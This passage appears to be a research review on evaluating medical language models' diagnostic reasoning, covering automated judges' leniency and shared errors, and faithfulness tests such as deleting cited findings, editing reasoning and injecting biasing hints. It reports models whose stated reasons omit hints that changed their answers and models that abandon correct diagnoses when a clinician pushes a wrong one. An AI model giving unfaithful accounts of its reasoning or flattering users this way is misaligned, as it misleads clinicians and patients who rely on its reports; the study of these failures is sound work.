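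The gap shows that GPT-4o-mini still wrote clearly after it had lost the information it needed. That is a danger to readers, who might expect a confused answer to look confused. The gap is weaker evidence that fluency fooled the judges, because a clearly written wrong answer should score high for communication and low for diagnosis, and the human graders had no trouble giving it both scores. To show that the judges were fooled, the researchers would have to rewrite the same reasoning in clumsier prose and see whether the approval rate fell.

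The judges may have made the simpler mistake of matching a disease mentioned in the reasoning with the answer key and overlooking the model's final choice. They saw each model's full reasoning, and the prompt had asked for three to five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4o-mini got the diagnosis wrong, the correct disease still appeared in its reasoning 68.6% of the time. In one case, the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B mentioned evidence for it but settled on duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. The human graders gave the diagnosis 0, and the automated judges gave it 1.

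### The same outputs with and without a rubric

The instructions a judge receives can change its scores more than the quality of the answer does. Baek and colleagues tested this on treatment plans for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. Four open models wrote the plans, once from the patient's details alone and once with reference documents, which were meant to produce better plans. The same four models then scored every plan on seven questions, such as whether the plan warned of side effects. They did this with and without a rubric written for that patient, in 82,944 sessions.

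| | Without the patient's rubric | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100, across the seven questions | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Share of scores of 80 or higher | 41% to 52% | 11% to 34% |
| Lead of plans written with reference documents | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |
| Effect of telling the judge to be strict instead of lenient | 1.3 to 3.5 points lower | 4.2 to 8.2 points lower |

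Without the rubric, the judges gave most plans a score in the seventies or eighties. With it, the lead of the plans written with reference documents grew by a factor of 1.76 to 5.10, depending on the question. On all seven questions, the judges scored plans by the model Gemma-4 above those by Qwen-3.5 without the rubric, but below them with it. Asking the judges to reason step by step made little difference.

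The most plausible explanation is that a judge can't check for required content without information about what is required. The largest drop, nearly 50 points, was on whether the treatment met South Korea's insurance reimbursement rules, which a general-purpose model may not have learned in detail.

However, the scoring method changed along with the rubric. Judges with a rubric gave each required element 0, 1 or 2, and a program added up the points. Judges without one chose a single number from 0 to 100. Breaking the task into small decisions could have spread out the scores by itself. The study had no physicians' scores for the plans, so it shows that the rubric separated the plans more, but not that it ranked them more accurately. If the reference documents and the rubric drew on the same guidelines, the judges may partly have rewarded plans for repeating them.

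Researchers should still be wary of any reasoning score from a judge that had no case-specific rubric. Two explanations that both get 76 may be equally good, or the judge may give 76 to anything that reads well.

### Scores that avoid the ends of the scale

Judges can also crowd their scores toward the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the clock-drawing test, in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet 597 drawings to score, about 100 at each level.

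GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four. Its score was within one point of the reference score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as an image model trained on thousands of scored clocks. But of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5, GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 and a 4 to 60. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0. It did use the top score, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a reference score of 4.

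Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since any wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 5 has to be too low. The trained image model is a useful comparison because it faced the same limit. It erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is statistically significant but not huge.

The researchers tried two ways to improve GPT-5's accuracy. Showing it 30 drawings with their scores raised its accuracy on true 5s from 22% to 52%, but accuracy on true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, reduced accuracy on true 5s to 5%.

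The same percentages may not apply to written reasoning. If judges do score explanations in a similar way, an explanation that deserves the lowest score for an invented finding would often get the next one up, and a flawless explanation would lose a point. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference between them would shrink from four points to two. The jury used by Bassett and colleagues would then be less likely to produce a three-point gap between diagnosis and reasoning, the only kind of mismatch they looked for.

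An accuracy figure that counts near misses as correct hides this problem. Researchers can show it by publishing a table of the judge's scores against the physicians' for each level of the scale.

### Judges that almost never abstain

Philipp and colleagues instructed both physicians and language-model judges to abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. Their full set had 19,000 answers, one from each of five models to each of 3,800 German exam questions.

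The typical physician abstained on 2.68% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.74% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on 0.51% or less of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two smallest judges abstained more often, on 4.23% and 6.41% of answers, but showed no clear tendency to abstain more on harder questions.

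The comparison is a little unfair to the judges. Eight of the ten physicians work in neurology departments, so they had good reason to abstain on questions from other specialties. A language model is trained on text from all of these specialties and may need to abstain less often. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority of physicians on about one answer in eight and marked none of those answers as uncertain, so a research team that sent only the judge's uncertain cases to a physician would have missed them all.

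More abstention would help only if the judge abstained in cases it would otherwise get wrong, and Philipp and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Judges can also be too forgiving when another model fails to express doubt. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four model judges decided whether responses were suitably uncertain when important information was missing. On a sample of 50, the strictest clinician accepted 52% of the responses, and the judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more. Most of the judges were also more lenient than the clinicians' consensus, although the difference was weaker when they were compared with the most lenient clinician.

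### Where judges match physicians

Model judges do best on narrow questions that the text answers. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 simulated emergency conversations and decided whether the model had given in to the patient. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.936. The majority vote of three model judges agreed with one clinician at 0.957 and with the other at 0.936. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for small tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. Its F1 against one clinician was at least 0.97 on every task.

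The results for reasoning are good but less consistent. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared large commercial models with physicians on five sets of answers. On a set of teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a Claude model agreed with physicians 82% of the time, and physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On emergency cases, the figures were 91% and 88%. These results are much better than one would expect from the approval rates in CLExEval, and they are the best reason not to dismiss automated judges.

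No single model did this well on all five sets. On a third set, a Gemini model reached the physicians' level of agreement, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only about 30% of the time. GPT-5 graded too harshly there; its average score was 15 points below the physicians'. Someone who validated Claude on the teaching cases and then used it on the third set would have gotten grades that physicians usually disagreed with.

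Bassett and colleagues report that their jury of three models agreed with the original specialist panels more closely than a second set of specialists did. But the jury's kappa for reasoning was only 0.40, and the second set of specialists scored just 30 cases. Agreeing with physicians as often as other physicians do also isn't a high standard when physicians disagree with each other.

Correlation is an easier test than agreement. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a judge's scores on the IDEA reasoning rubric correlated at 0.86 with physicians' scores for 150 outputs. But a judge that scored every output exactly one point too high would have a correlation of 1. Its scores could be used to rank models fairly, but not to determine how many of their explanations were acceptable.

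Philipp and colleagues found that grades also depend on which model wrote the answers. Four of the five judges that graded their own answers marked them correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The answers were only a word or a short term, so a familiar writing style is very unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, a model that has learned something false will give it as an answer and then accept it when grading. The study compared these judges with other judges, not with physicians, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer.

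A judge's agreement with clinicians on one criterion is a poor predictor of its agreement on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes earlier work in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped only a little. It recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. For diagnostic reasoning, that would mean measuring agreement separately for invented findings, false medical facts and steps that don't follow, since a judge may catch the first kind of error and miss the third.

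### Agreement among models and agreement with clinicians

Several judges that give the same score are consistent, but they can all be wrong in the same way. The study of post-traumatic stress disorder by Oren and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how large the difference can be. Two clinicians and three judges checked 330 model-written descriptions of patients for 18 items. According to the paper, the judges agreed with each other at a median above 0.93, whatever information the writing model had received. (Its own table gives a median of about 0.92 for descriptions written from demographic details alone.)

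The median does not show agreement on the items that are hardest to judge. Five of the 18 items were psychological processes, such as a sense of current threat or a harmful way of coping. The table gives AC1 agreement for four of these in the descriptions written from demographic details alone.

| Psychological item | Between the two clinicians | Among the three judges | Among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
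| Sense of current threat | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Negative beliefs about the event or oneself | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Disturbed memory of the event | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Harmful ways of coping | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Oren and colleagues write that agreement among the models stayed close to perfect even here, but their table shows only moderate agreement. The striking result is in the last column. If two clinicians both answer "absent" and three judges all answer "present", the raters within each group agree perfectly, but only four of the ten possible pairs of raters match. Something like this seems to have happened with the sense of threat.

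The two groups' labels support this reading. The clinicians found a sense of threat in 86% of descriptions when the writing model had received a full plan of the patient's psychology, but in only 19% when it had received just demographic details. One of the judges, scoring a larger set of 15,000 descriptions, marked a sense of threat only about 7 percentage points less often without the plan. It apparently treated almost any description of a traumatised person as evidence that the person felt threatened.

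Running the same judge many times or adding two more judges wouldn't have revealed this, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges share.

The judges did better in the study's second exercise, in which two clinicians and two judges looked for causal links, such as whether the patient's coping made the sense of threat worse. Agreement between clinicians and judges averaged 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.63 between the two clinicians. Both groups followed the same explicit standard, under which a link counted only if the influence was stated in the text. The judges may have done better because this standard left them less room to read a process into the text.

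### Judges and claimed cognitive biases

None of these validations covered claimed cognitive biases, and the usual comparison with physicians wouldn't work well for them. In the study by Zwaan and colleagues, physicians agreed on individual biases at a kappa of 0.044 at most. A judge that assigned bias labels almost at random could therefore agree with physicians as well as they agreed with each other.

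A written definition would make the judge more consistent, but it would also determine many of the verdicts. If the prompt used AHRQ's definition of premature closure, which requires only that the information was incomplete, three different judges could accept the claim "the clinic physician closed the case prematurely" in every run while reading the notes and applying the definition correctly. If the definition also required that the physician had made no plan in case he was wrong, they could all reject the same claim. In both cases the judges would agree because of the prompt, so their agreement wouldn't show which definition physicians ought to use.

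Researchers can measure this by grading the same claims under two or three published definitions and reporting how many verdicts change. They should also allow the "indeterminate" grade from Jiang and colleagues' rubric, although the results on abstention suggest that many judges would rarely use it.

A safer use of a judge is to check the facts on which a bias claim depends. For a claim of anchoring, the judge could check whether the physician examined the lower right abdomen at the first visit, what he found, and whether he received new information before the patient left. Judges have matched physicians best on narrow questions about a text, such as these. A physician can then decide whether the answers amount to anchoring.

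## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the diagnosis

A justification reads the same whether or not its reasons produced the diagnosis, so neither a physician nor an automated judge can test faithfulness by reading more carefully.

Readers who try to judge whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer tend to disagree. Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, had three small models sort intensive-care records by the type of breathing support each patient received. Two reviewers read the reasoning behind correct answers, looking for two signs of unfaithfulness: mistakes that the model later fixed without acknowledging them, and illogical shortcuts to the answer. Their agreement was generally low. Although the task wasn't diagnosis, diagnostic reasoning is unlikely to be easier to judge this way.

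Researchers can test whether a finding affected the diagnosis by changing only that finding, such as deleting the young man's rebound tenderness, and running the model again. If the diagnosis changes more often than it does between two runs on an identical case, the finding made a difference. This comparison is necessary because language models usually generate words partly at random, so the answer can change even when the case stays the same.

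### A cited drug history that made no difference

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran this kind of test with six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again.

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The model had to choose the most likely finding from further tests. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, a disorder caused by a missing piece of a chromosome.

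| Concept the model cited | Answer after its removal |
|---|---|
| Small jaw and cleft palate | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's drug and alcohol history | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed |

The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer, here 3/5, or 0.60.

The model cited the mother's history but gave the same answer without it, so the answer didn't depend on the history when the other findings were present. Bolla and colleagues call the history a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason made up to fit an answer already chosen, which may be right but isn't established by this result. The model could have counted the history as evidence for DiGeorge syndrome even though the other findings were already enough for that diagnosis. Removing the history could also have made the model less confident without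 changing its answer.

The history was a poor reason for the diagnosis because lithium in pregnancy has a known link with a malformed tricuspid valve, and a tricuspid abnormality was one of the wrong options. A physician could have objected to this reason without running an experiment.

The last two rows of the table are doubtful for a different reason. The published summary of the question doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, and low parathyroid hormone appears only as an answer option. If the researchers deleted that option, the model had to choose another one. If there was nothing to delete, the change was probably random. Counting only findings about the patient and her mother, the score would be one out of three.

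Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, but some of those changes were probably random. When the researchers asked each unedited question ten times, the models' answers were consistent about 88% of the time on average. If the removal tests involved the same randomness, about 12% of answers would have changed without any removal, which is about half of the reported effect. For OpenBioLLM-8B, the least consistent model, answers changed in 28% of removal tests, and by the same estimate about 27% would have changed anyway.

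Randomness may also explain what the paper calls the "correctness paradox". Removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But models also tend to answer less consistently on questions they get wrong, and inconsistent answers will often change after any edit. Subtracting the rate at which each model changes its answers when questions are repeated unedited would show how much of the paradox remains.

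*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a changed answer doesn't prove the explanation was faithful. If deleting rebound tenderness from the case changes the diagnosis, the tenderness mattered, but the model may still have misdescribed how, or left out something that mattered more.

### Findings that can replace each other

Suppose the movement of the young man's pain and his rebound tenderness are each enough for a model to choose appendicitis over gastroenteritis. The diagnosis would change only if both were deleted, so a test that removes one finding at a time will count both as unused.

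Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, deal with this problem by testing combinations of findings. They also measure how strongly the model prefers a diagnosis. The margin $v$ is the model's score for that diagnosis minus its score for the closest rival, so a positive margin means that the model chooses it. For two findings $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

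$$I = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

In the young man's case, the margin for appendicitis might be −1 with neither finding and 2 with either or both. The interaction is then 2 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −3. The negative value means the two findings overlap, which single deletions don't detect because removing either finding alone leaves the margin at 2.

Measuring the margin can also reveal effects on confidence. In one case, the researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The Qwen2.5-7B model's margin for that diagnosis fell by 9.50, but its diagnosis stayed the same, so Bolla and colleagues' test would have counted the family history as unused. Another model, BioMistral-7B, changed its diagnosis even though its margin fell by only 6.13.

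Testing every combination of eight findings takes 256 runs per case, and even stopping at three findings at a time takes 93. Testing only single findings or pairs takes fewer runs but misses many invalid effects. Medical reviewers looked at 130 of the strongest effects and judged 111 reasonable and 11 invalid, for example when "no recent travel" made an asthma attack seem more likely. Testing single findings caught none of the 11, and testing pairs caught four. This comparison somewhat favors testing three findings at a time, because the reviewers' sample came from those results.

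The five models in this study answered with a letter and gave no reasons, so the study shows which findings influenced a diagnosis but not whether the models would have cited them. Asking models for their reasons and comparing these with the influential combinations of findings would test faithfulness much better than deleting one finding at a time.

### Damaging the written reasoning

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the altered version. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with 14 models on multiple-choice medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, swapped a decisive word, inserted a neutral sentence or changed the order of the steps. The median effect on accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. They also compared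 step-by-step reasoning with direct answering in nine of the models, and the median model did 0.4 points worse with the reasoning.

These results suggest that the models didn't need most of the reasoning they wrote. They don't show that the models didn't use it the first time, because the question was still in the prompt and a model could solve it again from the beginning. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

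Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, for instance by reversing a negation, changing "mild" to "severe", or changing the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of these tests, the new reasoning didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

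That example is clearly a failure to read the question, but most of the 72.9% are harder to interpret. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and concluded that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. Good reasoning also doesn't have to mention every detail. Deleting a whole sentence changed between 33% and 72% of answers, so the answers depended at least partly on the question's text.

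The paper calls such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. Xu and colleagues explain that this is a weaker claim than calling it "unfaithful", which would also mean that it misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a physician check the answer. Most of the models were small, and for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 the researchers could compare only the answers, not the reasoning.

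### Supplying correct stages in ClinHallu

In the ClinHallu experiments from June 2026, Yang and colleagues replaced parts of the model's reasoning with correct versions instead of damaging them. They replaced its reading of the image, its recall of medical knowledge, or both, and the model then wrote the remaining stages and answered again. They never replaced the last stage, in which the model combines the two. Doing so would nearly have given away the answer. The table shows the 11 models' average gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

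| What the researchers supplied | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MedFrameQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image reading | 15.5 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Correct recall | 4.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 33.4 |
| Both | 20.0 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 43.4 |

In ClinHallu, the written reasoning clearly affected the answer. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues because the two experiments changed the reasoning in different ways. Xu and colleagues deleted steps, which a model can usually rebuild because it wrote them. ClinHallu supplied the correct reading of images the model had misread, an error the model can't fix so easily by itself.

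The gains probably overstate the harm done by the models' own mistakes. On MedFrameQA, Gemini-3-Flash gained 14.3 points when it received a correct image reading and another 7.8 when it also received correct recall. Yet when the model had a correct image reading, the judge found errors in its recall on only 5.5% of the questions, so the supplied text must have done more than correct those errors. It may well have hinted at the answer, since another language model wrote it and the researchers kept only text that supported the right answer.

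Supplying correct stages also turned some right answers into wrong ones. On MedXpertQA, a correct image reading fixed 42% of the wrong answers but made 22% of the right ones wrong. Some of those right answers may have depended on a misread image, with a second error cancelling the first. Others may have changed at random, or because the supplied description left out a detail the model needed.

A more direct test would take cases where a model misread the image but gave the right diagnosis, correct only the image reading, and count how many diagnoses are still right. If nearly all are, the misreading was probably irrelevant, but if many become wrong, the models had relied on the misreading to get the right answer.

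### Inducing a bias

Researchers can test for a bias by adding a biasing statement to the case and measuring how the model's accuracy changes. Graders only mark the diagnoses against a key and don't have to decide whether a passage of the model's writing shows anchoring, so the poor agreement that Zwaan and colleagues found between physicians doesn't affect the result.

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, used this approach in a benchmark called BiasMedQA. They took 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added one of seven sentences, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that [incorr] is the correct answer", with a wrong option in place of "[incorr]". The six models, all from 2023 or earlier, became 10% to 26% less accurate. The sentence about colleagues lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 24.9%, and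 the sentence meant to induce confirmation bias lowered it the least, by 8.1%.

The paper also gives an average fall of 37.4% for GPT-3.5. This must be a relative fall, which would explain why it is outside the 10% to 26% range. GPT-3.5 scored 49.7% without the added sentences, so an average fall of 37.4 percentage points would have left its average score at 12.3%, below the 23.9% it scored in its worst condition.

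The experiment shows that the sentences lowered accuracy, but the researchers supplied the names of the biases. All seven sentences mention a wrong answer, and the mention alone might lead a model to choose it. Mentioning the same answer in a neutral sentence would show how much the colleagues' opinion contributed.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned the same 1,273 questions into conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, and the tested model interviewed the patient over three rounds before choosing one of four answers. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong answer and emphasised whatever seemed to support it.

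| Model | Accuracy with neutral patient | Accuracy with biased patient | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |

With the biased patient, 46.7% to 81.0% of errors matched the patient's belief, depending on the model. Zuo and colleagues compare this with one-third, the share expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. That baseline is too low, because they chose the most misleading of the three as the patient's belief. Models would probably have picked it in more than a third of their errors even with a neutral patient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 46.7% may therefore not be much above normal, although GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81.0% is hard to explain without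 the patient's influence.

In a further experiment, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, handled the whole consultation, and the biased patient lowered its accuracy only from 87.2% to 85.1%. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did the interviewing and o1-mini only chose the diagnosis, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 63.7%. Much of the harm must therefore have occurred during the interview, so a grader who read only the final justification would not have seen it.

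The models in that study are old, but newer ones can also be misled. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model produced a differential diagnosis alone, then produced another after seeing a clinician's reasoning and being told to do its own analysis. The clinician's list of diagnoses was either an expert's, which included the correct one, or a misleading list that omitted it.

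On average, the expert's input made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, though some of this improvement probably came from copying. Misleading input made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 dropped by 10.4 points with its optional reasoning turned off and by no more than 4.4 at higher settings.

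The researchers then argued with the models. When GPT-4o had started with a wrong diagnosis, it always accepted the correct one. But it also abandoned a correct diagnosis in 97.0% of cases when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so a physician would learn almost nothing from its agreement. The GPT-5 versions that reasoned before answering accepted only about 27% of the corrections and gave up a correct diagnosis about 6% of the time.

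GPT-5, run without extra reasoning, accepted the wrong diagnosis more often when it came with reasons (45.7%) than when it was merely asserted (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, accepting it 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons more critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative, though they acknowledge that their experiments can't confirm this. Calling both reactions "authority bias" would hide the fact that the two models responded to stated reasons in opposite ways.

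### Hints that the reasons leave out

If a hint changes a model's answer, a faithful justification should mention the hint. BiasMedQA and the biased-patient study couldn't check this, because their models gave only a letter as the final answer.

Researchers outside medicine have tested whether models' stated reasons produced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put cues into prompts and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. *MamaReason* (2026) cites that work and a later study by Chen and colleagues (2025) as showing that explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. Training models to reason at length seems to help, but not reliably. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, although it tested only hints about what the user believed. In another experiment, on 445 logic puzzles,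 DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

If that pattern carried over to medicine, it would affect correct diagnoses most. A physician might tell a model that she suspected appendicitis and get that diagnosis back with no mention of her remark. She would take it for an independent second opinion, although it was partly her own. The clinician-input study found something close to this. Models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs before they saw the expert's list and in 93.5% afterwards, despite instructions to work independently. The study measured this overlap but did not check whether the models credited the clinician.

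Pungitore and colleagues tried a medical version of the hint test. They suggested a wrong answer in the prompt and asked the models to say so if they used it. Accuracy was generally lowest when the prompt contained a hint, so the hints did affect the answers. However, the researchers did not report how often the models disclosed the hint.

To test this on diagnoses, researchers could run each case with and without a remark such as "my colleague thinks it is a kidney stone", select the cases in which the diagnosis changed to kidney stone, and count how many justifications mention the colleague. They would need to measure the change in diagnosis as well as the mentions, because a model can acknowledge a suggestion without using it. They would also need repeated runs without the remark, because some diagnoses would change by chance and their justifications would have no influence to disclose.

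### Claims about a past misdiagnosis

These experiments can't show whether bias led a human physician to a past misdiagnosis. Researchers can rerun a model from an identical prompt as often as they like, but testing the claim that "the clinic physician anchored on gastroenteritis" in the same way would require sending the same physician back to the same patient without his first impression, which is impossible. Evidence that GPT-4o follows a confident clinician also doesn't show what this physician did.

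Experiments on other physicians could give only the probability that a colleague's suggestion caused a particular physician's error. Suppose 25% of physicians normally miss a case of appendicitis and 40% miss it after a colleague suggests gastroenteritis. If the suggestion never prevents an error, it caused 15 of every 40 errors that followed it, or 37.5%. Nobody could tell which of those 40 physicians would have made the error anyway.

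Researchers can, however, test what produces a model's claim of anchoring. They could give the model the notes from the young man's first visit with two different endings, as Zwaan and colleagues did with physicians, and ask whether his physician anchored. If the answer is yes only when the patient ends up in surgery, the outcome produced the claim. A justification that mentioned only how the physician examined the patient would then be unfaithful, although the physician might still have anchored.
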